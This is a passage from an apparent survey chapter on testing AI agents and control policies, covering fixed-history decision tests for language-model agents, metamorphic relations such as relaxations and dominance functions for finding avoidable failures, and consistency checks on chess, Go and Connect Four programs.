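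The check doesn't involve the tested system, so passing it doesn't show that the system uses the facts. It is also conclusive only if the tester can list every possible situation. In natural data, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the questions are sufficient.

Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the facts were certain to be sufficient. Each had a history that established eight yes-or-no facts and an ordered list of four rules. The system had to apply the first rule whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. Four of the facts determined which rule applied, and the other four were distractors that suggested tempting but wrong actions. JEV's accuracy depended on how it received the facts:

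| What JEV received | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| History alone | 79.1% |
| History and a list of the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| History and a list of the four distractors | 75.1% |
| List of all eight facts, without the history | 100% |

JEV could find the facts in the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. It made 251 errors when given only the history. In 125 of them it applied a later rule when an earlier one also held, in 103 it acted on a distractor, and in 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's answers about the facts, 99.6% of the resulting actions were correct.

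Other systems failed for other reasons. Clef's accuracy rose by 33 points when Li, Krishnan and Padman removed the distractors. GPT-6.1 had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of its 86 errors. In the original household tasks, giving JEV facts chosen for their relevance to the decision raised its accuracy by only 5 points, but telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching or cleaning an object, raised it by 16. Systems that show the same pattern of right facts and wrong actions can therefore need different fixes.

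#### Putting a number on misjudgement

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied this pattern in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into the wall.

They split the expected loss from an action into two parts. The *belief–action gap* is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given what it believes. The *value of perfect information* is what the agent would still lose, because of its uncertainty, if it took that best action. Suppose an agent in the corridor will see the lock only after its first move and thinks the door is 70% likely to be locked. With the values from the earlier table, going left is worth 0.569 on average and going right 0.544. If the agent goes right, the belief–action gap is 0.025.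 An agent that knew the state of the lock would average 0.615, so this agent loses a further 0.046 by not knowing it.

Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning before acting reduced their model's average belief–action gap from 0.467 to 0.268. But they had to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its choices. The estimated values predicted only 45% of new actions after reasoning, so the size of the gap is less certain than the direction of the change.

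### Removing the history

A system may choose the right action without using the history. To test this, Li, Krishnan and Padman deleted the past actions and observations, leaving only the goal and the current observation. In household tasks that depended on an earlier sighting, JEV's accuracy fell from 87% to 14% and Gemma's from 93% to 23%. In the grid world BabyAI, where the current view usually shows what to do next, JEV's accuracy fell only from 73% to 70% and Gemma's rose from 76% to 80%. A good score in BabyAI is therefore little evidence that a system can use the history.

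Long histories caused difficulty mainly when the agent still had to search. JEV's accuracy while searching dropped from 72% to 48% once the history exceeded seven steps. But when Li, Krishnan and Padman inserted up to 15 irrelevant steps between a crucial observation and the decision, no competent system lost more than three points. This suggests that agents find it harder to remember which places they have already searched than to recall something from long ago.

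### Answer keys that are too strict

Li, Krishnan and Padman also replayed the wrong decisions in the simulators to see how much worse they made the outcome. Depending on the system and simulator, 5% to 42% of the fast systems' "wrong" actions were as good as the best ones. Among the "wrong" actions that GPT-6.1 chose after reading every fact correctly, the share was 34% in the household tasks, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in the cooking games. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because the replay uses the real layout and the agent knew only part of it. Even so, the figures for GPT-6.1 show that an incomplete answer key distorts the scores of strong systems most, because they make few real errors.

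For the customer service tasks, the answer key came from recorded runs that had succeeded. GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer or checked the records again where the recorded agent had made a different tool call, and these choices accounted for 80% of its errors on those tasks. Whether such caution is a fault depends on what the company wants.

In *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. One agent completed 16% of tasks when Im and colleagues accepted only the recorded action, and 34% when they accepted any valid action. Human judges who checked the full records of the agent's runs put the figure at 32%.

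That close agreement hides an error in the other direction. After each valid choice, the test moves on to the next recorded screen, as if the agent had taken the recorded action. The test therefore returns an agent that starts a long detour to the short route. On tasks with the most crowded screens, the fixed-history test gave a success rate of 48%, compared with 17% from the human judges.

Paired tests avoid part of the problem, since the tester can see whether an action changed without knowing which actions are correct. But the tester still needs the answer key to decide which edits are relevant. In the two-row corridor, moving down is a best first move whether the door is locked or open. If the answer key lists only "left" when the door is locked and only "right" when it is open, unlocking the door looks strongly relevant, and an agent that correctly moves down both times fails the test.

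### Histories the agent would not have produced

The main objection to fixed histories is that the tested agent might never have produced them. In the simulators of Li, Krishnan and Padman, the histories came from each environment's expert program, a version of it that acted at random 20% of the time, and another that issued invalid commands. No language model produced any of them. The tested agent might choose differently after a history of its own actions and remarks.

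In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) handed partly finished software-repair runs from one small language model to another and measured how soon the new model departed from the recorded run. When the handover came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases. When the original model continued instead, its first action differed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. After an early handover, only 3–8% of the later recorded states were still on the new model's path. Each model solved at most 3% of the tasks on its own, so stronger models might behave differently.

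Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, worked out how far this mismatch can mislead a tester who compares two agents. They calculate how likely each agent is to take every action in a shared set of recorded runs, and use the differences to estimate how much the agents would differ in runs of their own. The mismatch can add an error of up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,T_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

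Here $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a run, and $\varepsilon$ is the most the two agents' log-probabilities for any action can differ. The mismatch $\lambda$ is 0 if the recorded runs have the same distribution as the agents' own runs and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The error grows with the length of the run, but so does the true difference between the agents, which is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 T$ for runs of length $T$. If all runs are equally long, the error can therefore reach a fraction $\lambda$ of the largest possible difference. The recorded runs give no guarantee about the true difference when $\lambda$ is 1.

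In practice, the recordings were more informative than this worst case suggests. Fujikawa and colleagues compared their estimates for all 28 pairs of eight models with differences measured in real runs. The rank correlation was 0.95, although the estimates were typically 7.5 times too large. The recordings came from the same eight models, which kept the mismatch small, but the correlation was still 0.88 with recordings from only two models. Fixed histories can therefore show which agents behave alike, but not how much they differ, and they can't reveal differences in situations that no recorded run reaches.

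A tester can also make the history more like the agent's own. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a phone agent to choose the action at each step of a recorded run. When its choice matches the recorded action, they put its own action and reasoning into the history for later steps. This raised the average scores of all eight models tested by 0.05 to 3.7 points. Across six models, the new scores also correlated better with success on live phones. But the agent always stays on the recorded path, so they don't regard the method as a substitute for live tests.

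The mismatch matters less for a minimal pair than for an overall score. Both versions share the same history, so a difference between the agent's two choices still shows that it responds to the edit in that situation. How often the agent would get into such a situation remains uncertain, but the tester can reduce this uncertainty by recording the agent's own runs and editing those.

Better recordings don't help with the other part of the objection, that a single decision can't show whether the agent would recover from a mistake. Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that they did not test agents acting in a live environment, but their replays do show how far a mistake would set the agent back if it played perfectly afterwards. In the household tasks, 86–90% of wrong actions added at most one step to the best remaining plan. In the cooking games, 6% of wrong actions made success impossible when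 the system had read every fact correctly, compared with 20% when it had misread one. To learn whether an agent would actually recover, the tester has to let it continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents by keeping the recorded history up to one search, deleting one of the ten documents found, and letting the agent carry on.

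## Finding avoidable failures by comparing harder and easier states

Running an agent to the end of a run shows whether it fails, but not whether it could have avoided the failure. Suppose a simulated car starts at 100 km/h, ten metres behind a stopped lorry, with another car alongside. Any policy would crash from there, so the crash is not evidence against the tested policy.

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls a state a *bug* only if some other policy would do better from it. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be how well policy $\pi$ does from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the best any policy can do from there. The state is a bug if the two values differ. The tester chooses what $V$ measures, such as the total cost of the run or just whether the car crashes, and it need not match the reward used in training.

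This definition covers everything the policy does after $s$, so the first action from a bug state may be correct. It also covers mistakes that no single action reveals. In the corridor without a discount or time limit, both directions are always optimal, so an agent that steps left and right forever never takes a wrong action, yet it never gets through the door. Steinmetz and colleagues use a similar example and leave open how to find the decisions that cause a bug.

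To confirm a bug, the tester has to show that a better result is possible. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that optimistic estimates of the best result can't show this on their own. For example, knowing that no plan takes fewer than 3 moves doesn't show that a policy's 7 moves were too many.

### A harder state as evidence

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses a policy's own behaviour in a harder state as evidence that its failure in an easier one was avoidable. Suppose a car gets through traffic safely, but crashes when the tester removes one of the other cars and reruns the scenario. The crash was avoidable, because the car could have driven exactly as it did before.

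An edit that makes a state no harder to solve is a *relaxation*. State $t$ relaxes state $s$ if, for every policy starting in $s$, some policy starting in $t$ succeeds on every random seed where the first one succeeds. If the edit removes a car from the road, for example, the second policy can drive as if the car were still there.

Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves. If $t$ relaxes $s$ and the policy fails more often from $t$, then

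$$P_\pi(t) > P_\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t).$$

The first inequality is the test result. The second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the third because $t$ is no harder than $s$. The tested policy therefore does worse from $t$ than it could. For example, if it fails in 10% of runs from $s$ and 30% from $t$, another policy fails in at most 10% of runs from $t$, so at least 20 of the 30 percentage points were avoidable.

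To compare driving states this way, the tester only needs to know that less traffic is no harder than more traffic. Earlier tests of driving systems relied on rules about the right action, such as slowing down by 25% in rain.

Whether removing a car makes a state easier depends on the simulator. In the driving game that Eniser and colleagues used, the other cars never change lane or speed, so removing one doesn't affect the rest. If the other drivers reacted, one might accelerate into the gap and make the road more dangerous.

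### One seed or all seeds

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs, but another test needs only one run of the policy from each state, with the same random seed. If the policy succeeds from $s$ and fails from the easier state $t$, Eniser and colleagues call the failed run a *seed-bug*, because another policy would have succeeded under that seed.

A seed-bug is not always a mistake. Suppose a driving policy can choose between two roads, and a rockfall hits the first in 1% of seeds and the second in 10%. A policy that takes the first road will crash under a few seeds for which the second was clear. Each of those crashes is a seed-bug, even though the policy chose the safer road. In an environment without chance, seed-bugs and bugs are the same.

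The seed version also depends on matched randomness, because the guarantee fails if the easier run contains a car that the harder run does not.

### How the search works

Eniser and colleagues' program, π-fuzz, first builds a pool of test states. It repeatedly picks a starting point, usually a state already in the pool, and takes a short random walk from there. Some walks use random actions and others use actions sampled from the policy, because in some games random actions quickly lead to states where no policy can avoid failure. The program keeps the new state only if it is far enough from every state in the pool, to avoid testing near-duplicates.

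The program then runs the policy from each state in the pool. If the policy fails, the program tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of that state and reports a seed-bug as soon as the policy succeeds from one of them. An extended version also takes the states from which the policy succeeds, makes them slightly easier, and checks whether the policy fails.

Eniser and colleagues tested one trained policy in each of three games:

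| | Highway | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reach the end of a two-lane road | land on two legs | walk across rough ground |
| Easier version | remove a car ahead | lower the ground | smooth the ground |
| Policy's average return | 21 (best possible about 30) | 175 (best possible 200) | 302 (300 for finishing, plus small bonuses) |
| Average seed-bugs found | 71.2 | 59.1 | 13.3 |

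The walker's average return was about as high as it could be, yet the program found 13 states from which the walker fell when it could have stayed upright. If smoother ground really is easier, these are true bugs, because the walker's movements involve no chance. But the test states came from walks of up to 25 steps, and the walker may rarely get into such positions by itself, so the count doesn't measure how often avoidable falls would happen in normal use.

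Highway is small enough to compute exactly which failures are avoidable. The full test, which compares failure probabilities, found an average of 553.2 bugs, while a perfect oracle found 588.7. The seed version found 71.2 of 79.8 bugs, far fewer than the full test because it ignores every state from which the policy happens to succeed under the chosen seed. Eniser and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, that the policy should not change its action when the road gets easier. That rule found only 40.3 true seed-bugs, because a policy can choose the same first action in both states and fail later.

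In LunarLander, a search for better solutions showed that at least half of the policy's failures from the test states were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have at least doubled the true number of bugs. Of the seed-bugs that comparing harder and easier states found in LunarLander, 98% were also bugs when Eniser and colleagues compared failure probabilities.

Those probabilities are estimates from 50 runs per state, but the proof assumes exact values. If a policy fails in 10% of runs from both states, the harder one will appear safer in about 43% of comparisons. With up to 500 comparisons per test state, some false alarms are likely wherever part of the risk is unavoidable. A tester can guard against them by rerunning each suspicious pair before reporting a bug.

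### What these comparisons miss

If the policy fails from both the harder and the easier state, the comparison can't show whether either failure was avoidable. For example, a driver that crashes at every junction, with or without traffic, would pass every test that removes a car. In Highway, the perfect oracle found failures that the comparison missed, because the policy did no better in any of the harder versions that the program tried.

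Large edits are valid but rarely reveal avoidable failures. Removing all other cars makes the road easier, but even a poor driver seldom crashes on an empty road. Similarly, if a policy already crashes among five cars, it is unlikely to survive among fifteen. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small edit at a time, which keeps the two states close enough in difficulty that the policy might do worse on the easier one.

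A policy may fail in an easier state because that state is unfamiliar. For example, a policy trained only in heavy traffic might crash on an empty road. This is still a bug by the definition, since a better policy would not crash, but it may only require more varied training, whereas a crash in familiar traffic suggests that the policy judges gaps badly. To find out whether unfamiliarity is the cause, the tester can check how often similar states came up in training, or add some to the training and run the pair again.

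### Measuring how much easier a state is

The key-fetcher passes the relaxation test because unlocking the door never makes it slower. To detect its failure, the tester has to know how much easier the unlocked door makes the corridor.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, use *dominance functions* for this. Let $h^*(s)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan from $s$. A dominance function $D$ satisfies

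$$D(s,t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t),$$

so if $D(s,t)=3$, the cheapest plan from $t$ costs at least 3 less than the cheapest plan from $s$. If $D$ is negative, $t$ may be harder, but only by a limited amount. A value of $-\infty$ gives no information.

Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the cost of the policy's own plan from $s$, or infinity if it never reaches the goal. When $c_\pi(s)$ is finite, state $t$ is a bug if

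$$c_\pi(s) - c_\pi(t) < D(s,t).$$

Rearranging this gives the proof:

$$c_\pi(t) > c_\pi(s) - D(s,t) \ge h^*(s) - D(s,t) \ge h^*(t).$$

The policy's plan from $s$ thus puts a limit of $c_\pi(s) - D(s,t)$ on the cost of the best plan from $t$, and the policy has exceeded it. Three edits to the corridor show how this works:

| Edit | $D(s,t)$ | Moves before edit | Best plan after edit takes at most | Policy's moves after edit |
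|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | 0 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Move an open door three cells closer | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Add an obstacle that takes two moves to go round | −2 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The edited state exposes a bug in all three cases. The first is the original relaxation test, in which the tester knows only that unlocking can't make the corridor harder. In the second, the policy takes two fewer moves when it should take three fewer, a fault that the original test would miss. In the third, the edit makes the corridor harder, but not by enough to explain the policy's five extra moves.

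Unlocking the door in the original layout saves four moves. With $D = 4$, the key-fetcher fails because the difference between its two runs is 0.

#### Deriving the relation automatically

Eniser and colleagues wrote their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut and colleagues compute $D$ from a formal description of the task, in which a state is a list of variables such as the location of each parcel and lorry. Their program divides the variables into groups, calculates how much each group can contribute to the difference in cost, and adds the results. The calculation resembles a one-sided bisimulation, in that it looks for cases where the agent can match from $t$ whatever it could do from $s$. Using small groups keeps the calculation fast, but it may miss savings that depend on variables in different groups, so $D$ is often lower than the true difference.

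They used $D$ in two ways to test *ASNets*, neural networks that learn from small planning tasks to solve larger ones of the same type. In the first, the program changed one variable of a test state at a time and ran the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. This was slow because each comparison needed another run.

The second method keeps a record of the lowest cost, $u(s)$, that some plan is known to achieve from each state. When the program learns something about $s$, it also updates the limit for $t$:

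$$u(t) \leftarrow \min\{u(t),\; u(s) - D(s,t)\}.$$

If $u(t)$ falls below the cost of the policy's own plan, $t$ is a bug. Each run can therefore help judge many earlier and later test states without rerunning the policy. The record can also include costs from an ordinary search for better plans.

Eisenhut and colleagues compared both methods with a search that tries to shorten the policy's plan, or to find any plan at all if the policy found none. The table gives the percentage of test states that each method identified as bugs in four types of task:

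| Task | Search alone | Up to ten edited states | Shared record, no search | Shared record and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.4 |

State comparisons found fewer bugs than search and missed most of the bugs in Gripper and Storage, but they were faster. In three of the nine types of task, including Transport, a search-based method eventually found more bugs than the shared record combined with a short search, but it took over half an hour to catch up. Combining the record with the full search was at least as good as using either one alone in every type of task.

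*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) added a way to find bugs without an easier or harder state for comparison. Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, and if any of them does better from a state than the final one, that state is a bug. This can reveal failures that the final policy repeats in every related state. Among the block-stacking states that the policy solved, comparing states showed that a better plan existed in 0.3% of cases, while comparing the policy with earlier versions showed this in 65.3%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the figures were 28.2% for comparing states and 4.8% for comparing versions. Combining both methods with search found the most bugs, or tied for the most, in nearly every type of task.

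### Detours in simulated homes

Planning tasks come with a complete description of the state, but a household robot usually has to look for things. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied similar comparisons to four trained models that search for objects in simulated homes. One model took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when given an additional goal to visit on the way.

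They tested four changes, none of which should make the task shorter. For each, they used 200 original tasks and 200 changed ones:

| Change | Pairs in which the changed run was shorter |
|---|---|
| Look for a different object during the first quarter of the run | 33.6% |
| Replace one action in the middle of the run | 20.3% |
| Narrow the camera's field of view by up to a quarter | 36.9% |
| Change the lighting and the materials of objects | 37.0% |

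The average over all changes and models was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other testing methods. Most of that lead came from a filter that picks the most distinctive of several possible changes, such as the detour farthest from the original path. Without the filter, the average was 27.6%.

A shorter changed run shows that a shorter route existed, which is how Wu and colleagues define a non-optimal decision, but it doesn't show that the agent should have known about that route. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the room on the left or the one on the right, and both are equally close. An agent that tries the left room first has made no mistake, even if a detour to the right would have led it straight to the object. A forced detour can't reduce an ideal searcher's average number of steps over many homes, but it can easily reduce the number in one home. A fairer test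 would therefore compare averages over many layouts that look the same to the agent at the start.

Chance could also explain this. If lighting had no effect but route length varied from run to run, the changed run would still be shorter in nearly half of all pairs. A rate of 37% is thus hard to interpret without repeated runs without the edit as a control. Some individual cases are still informative. In one, a model took 149 steps to find a bed in bright light and 44 in dimmer light. According to Wu and colleagues, the model entered the bright room but missed the bed because it stood out less from its surroundings.

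### Training on the failures

Once a tester has a list of bug states, the agent can practise on them. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, did this in six simple games. Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of harder and easier states for each game. They paused training at regular intervals and ran the current policy several times from both states in each pair. If the return from the easier state was lower than from the harder one every time, they added the easier state to a list of possible starting points for later training runs.

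The list can contain the same state more than once, so the agent practises most on the states where it keeps failing. In five of the games, at most half of the training runs started from states on the list, and fewer did when returns were fluctuating. Without this limit, the agent might get worse at the normal task as it improves on the difficult states.

To see whether training on bug states helped, Eniser and colleagues compared policies with similar average returns. In LunarLander and Highway, policies trained on bug states had clearly fewer bugs than those trained as usual. The improvement was slight in two grid worlds, and the results were mixed for a road junction and the two-legged walker. Two policies can therefore have nearly the same return but differ considerably in how many avoidable failures they have. However, the bug counts come from the same pairs that supplied the extra starting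 points, so they don't show whether the agent also improved in states it had not practised.

With the extra practice on bug states, training produced high-return policies slightly less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in difficult games the agent forgets the normal task while it practises on these states, then forgets them when it returns to the normal task. In games with few bugs, it may memorise them.

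A tester can also use bug counts to choose among trained policies without changing the training. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing. The first picked the policy that solved the most validation tasks, and the second also considered how the policy did from additional states and how many of those were bugs. In Miconic, a lift-scheduling task, the policies chosen by the first method solved 99.3% of the test states, but 66.7% of the states were bugs, mostly because the plans were longer than necessary. With the second method, the figures were 100% and 47.5%. In another task, however, the second method's policies solved an average of 73 out of 84 problems, compared with 82 for the first method's. Using the same scores during training, to decide which policy to train further, improved the results mainly when training was short.

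## Relations based on similarity and symmetry

A tester can compare a harder state with an easier one only by knowing which is harder, and in many pairs neither is. The tester can still require the agent to behave alike in both states. For example, moving a car's starting position one centimetre to the left should barely change the agent's actions, and mirroring a corridor should mirror them.

Under an exact symmetry, the best policy does equally well from a state and its mirror image. If the tested policy does worse from one of them, it could have done better there, by the same argument as for an easier state. For example, an agent that takes 7 moves with the key on its left and 9 with the key on its right wasted at least two moves in the second corridor. Comparing actions is less informative. If the agent starts by going left in both corridors, it is wrong in one of them, but the pair alone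 isn't enough to determine which.

### Nine relations for similar starts

When states are similar but not identical, a test can't require exact equality, so the tester must decide how much difference to tolerate. MDPMORPH, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, uses nine relations, most of which set this tolerance with an adjustable threshold $\tau$. The relations cover one step, several steps or the whole run.

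At the level of one step, a slight change $\delta$ to the starting state should hardly change the first action:

$$s_0' = s_0 + \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert a_0 - a_0' \rVert < \tau_1.$$

If the actions are discrete, the two first actions must be identical, and the change to the state is at most 0.02. Two variants replace the random change with a constant shift or a rescaling.

At the level of several steps, three relations make the same kinds of change but compare how the runs end. If $f$ is the final step and $D$ measures the distance between two sequences, then for some $k$,

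$$s_0' = s_0 + \delta \;\Rightarrow\; D\big((s_{f-k},\dots,s_f),\,(s'_{f-k},\dots,s'_f)\big) < \tau_3.$$

A fourth relation starts both runs from the same state and lets one continue for longer. The longer run should collect at least a set margin more reward than the shorter one. This suits a car that earns reward for every second it stays in its lane. In a corridor with a penalty for each move, a perfect agent would fail the test unless the margin were negative.

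The last two relations compare whole runs from identical starts. One requires the sequences of states, $S$ and $S'$, to be close:

$$s_0' = s_0 \;\Rightarrow\; D(S, S') < \tau_4.$$

The other relation does the same for rewards. Random noise in the environment can push runs from identical starts apart, and these relations limit how much difference the noise may make. If the noise were fully matched too, a deterministic agent would repeat its run exactly and could never fail the test. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a failure in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*. They disabled a neuron in an agent that balances a pole on a cart. The damaged agent kept the pole up in one run, but in a second run from the same start it kept pushing the cart the wrong way until the pole fell.

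The theory behind the relations assumes an agent without memory, in addition to the Lipschitz continuity, deterministic agent and fixed noise mentioned earlier. Li, Zheng and colleagues added noise to two of their three environments to fit the noise assumption. Their check of Lipschitz continuity covered continuous quantities such as speed and angle but left out abrupt changes. This omission is significant for a spacecraft, because its contact with the ground is abrupt and decides whether it lands or crashes. Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that the tests may raise false alarms where the assumptions don't hold.

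### Thresholds trained on the present agent

A tester who knows the task well can choose the thresholds by hand, but Li, Zheng and colleagues trained them. They started each threshold at zero and ran the original agent on 4,000 test cases, raising the threshold whenever the agent broke the relation and lowering it slightly whenever it didn't. They then used deliberately damaged copies of the agent, called *mutants*, to check that the threshold was still strict enough to catch faults. They aimed for no false alarms on the original agent and as few missed mutants as possible.

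This procedure treats every violation by the original agent as a false alarm. For example, a car might turn its wheel 8 degrees more when it starts one centimetre further left. Training raises the threshold above 8 degrees. If a later version of the car turns its wheel 12 degrees more, the test detects the change. But the 8-degree difference may already be a fault, and the test cannot detect it. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore restrict trained thresholds to *regression testing*, which checks whether a new version has become worse than the one before.

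MDPMORPH was tested on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on two legs (BipedalWalker). Each task had 160 mutants, made by methods such as adding noise to the network's weights, swapping neurons or removing a layer. Half of the mutants were used to train the thresholds and the other half for evaluation, with 1,000 new test pairs in ten sets of 100. A set counted as detecting a mutant if at least one of its pairs broke the relation.

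| | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate of the nine relations | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Weakest and strongest relation | 0.54, 0.96 | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.96 |
| Runs completed by the original agent | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Runs completed by the mutants, on average | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| Mutants that did at least as well as the original | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

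Most of the mutants were so badly damaged that a tester could have found them by counting successes, which makes the high detection rates less informative. In CartPole and BipedalWalker, at least half of the mutants completed no runs. Every mutant broke at least one relation, including the nine that did as well as the original, so the relations detected changes that the success rate missed. It is unclear whether those changes were faults, because an agent can behave differently from the original without being worse.

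The relation that compares rewards over whole runs was the strongest overall, detecting 96–97% of mutants in every task. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that small errors add up in the rewards, whereas a single first action often doesn't involve the damaged neuron or layer.

### When nearby states call for different actions

A sound agent can break a similarity relation near a *decision boundary*, such as the angle at which a pole-balancing controller rightly switches from pushing left to pushing right. If that angle is exactly upright and the starting angles are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 radians, adding 0.02 radians moves the pole across the boundary in 20% of pairs. A tester who required the same push at both angles would fail a perfect policy on those pairs, and a set of 100 pairs would almost certainly contain at least one.

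A tester can avoid this by using only states in which one action is clearly better than the rest, if the action values are known. The tester can also let both runs continue and compare their returns, since the two pushes are about equally good when the pole is nearly upright. A third option, which the MDPMORPH tool offers, is to compare the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. If the probability of pushing left falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the preferred action changes but the policy has hardly reacted. Comparing probabilities doesn't help if the policy switches from near certainty in one action to near certainty in the other, which may be correct at a junction where the car must turn left or right.

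Relations that compare final states have a different problem in walking tasks, where Young and Pugeault found that tiny differences in state grow exponentially. The threshold must allow for most of that growth, or a sound walker will fail the test. A threshold that loose will still catch a mutant that falls over, but may miss one that walks slightly worse.

### Mirrored boards and forced moves

Board games have exact rules, so a tester can often prove that two positions are equivalent. They are also a good place to test agents that play better than any human, because no human can reliably say which move was right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used four checks:

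- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and no castling.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should give the same rating to the player whose turn it is.
- A forced move, where the player has only one legal option, should not change the expected result.
- The program's own recommended move should hardly change the rating, because the rating already assumes good play.

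The table shows how often the ratings in a pair differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but they still occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%). The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because Fluri and colleagues compared seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference. They also generated those boards at random with four pieces per side. Boards without pawns are rare in master games, so the program may have been less familiar with them.

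A wrong rating can lead to a wrong move. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. But a wrong rating doesn't always lead to a wrong move, since a program that rates a winning position as merely good may still choose the best continuation.

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan et al., 2022) tests Go programs by adding stones that should not change the best move. Adding two such stones could make the program KataGo play a losing move at some point in 58% of a set of recorded games. Amateur players who reviewed the examples confirmed that 90% of the moves were obviously inferior. The 58% comes from a deliberate search for harmful stones, so it doesn't show how often a random meaningless stone would mislead KataGo. KataGo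 was also limited to 50 simulations per move, which restricts how far it can look ahead.

More search makes such programs more consistent. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Later work on Stockfish, another chess program, also supports this. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* that Méndez and colleagues found deviations for every relation they tried on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced those results when Stockfish looked ten half-moves ahead, but found it much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. Each position had a depth beyond which the relations no longer produced any difference. A tester should therefore give the program the same search budget it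 has in actual use.

Hu and colleagues applied similar relations to six language models from late 2025, five of which answered without reasoning first. Each model rated 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. A pair counted as consistent if its two ratings differed by at most 300 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), roughly the value of a knight. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal instead of rating it, in 818 cases on the grounds that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king per side, so in those cases the models had misread the board.

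Ranking the models by the average difference between their ratings would have been misleading. GPT-5.1 had the largest average, 2,531 centipawns, but it gave ordinary ratings to both positions in 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average of 997 was based on only 32 pairs, because in the others it refused to rate a position or declared a forced win. Averaging only over answered pairs can reward a model for not answering.

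### Symmetries that the rules break

Some apparent symmetries are false. In chess, castling is a special move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. The king can castle only from its starting square, which is to one side of the centre, so reflecting the board from left to right puts it on a square where it can't castle. If castling was possible in the original position, the reflected position has fewer legal moves and may be worse for that player. A program is then right to rate the two positions differently. Rotating a board with pawns also creates a different game, because pawns move in only one direction. Swapping the sides is safer, because White's pawns and castling rights become Black's and Black's become White's.

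Fluri and colleagues avoided the problem by rotating and reflecting only boards without pawns or castling. Hu and colleagues kept some imperfect pairs. For 349 of their 500 left-right reflections, castling had been possible in the original position, so they used Stockfish to rate both positions and kept only pairs with nearly equal ratings. That is reasonable for testing much weaker models against a threshold of 300 centipawns, but it relies on another program's evaluation instead of a proof that the positions are equivalent. A tester couldn't use the same filter to test Stockfish, because it would remove the pairs that Stockfish rated inconsistently.

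An opponent can also break a symmetry. Gross and colleagues trained two agents to play Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. They fixed the first player's opening column and recorded who won:

| Opening column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player | wins | loses | loses | wins | wins | loses | wins |

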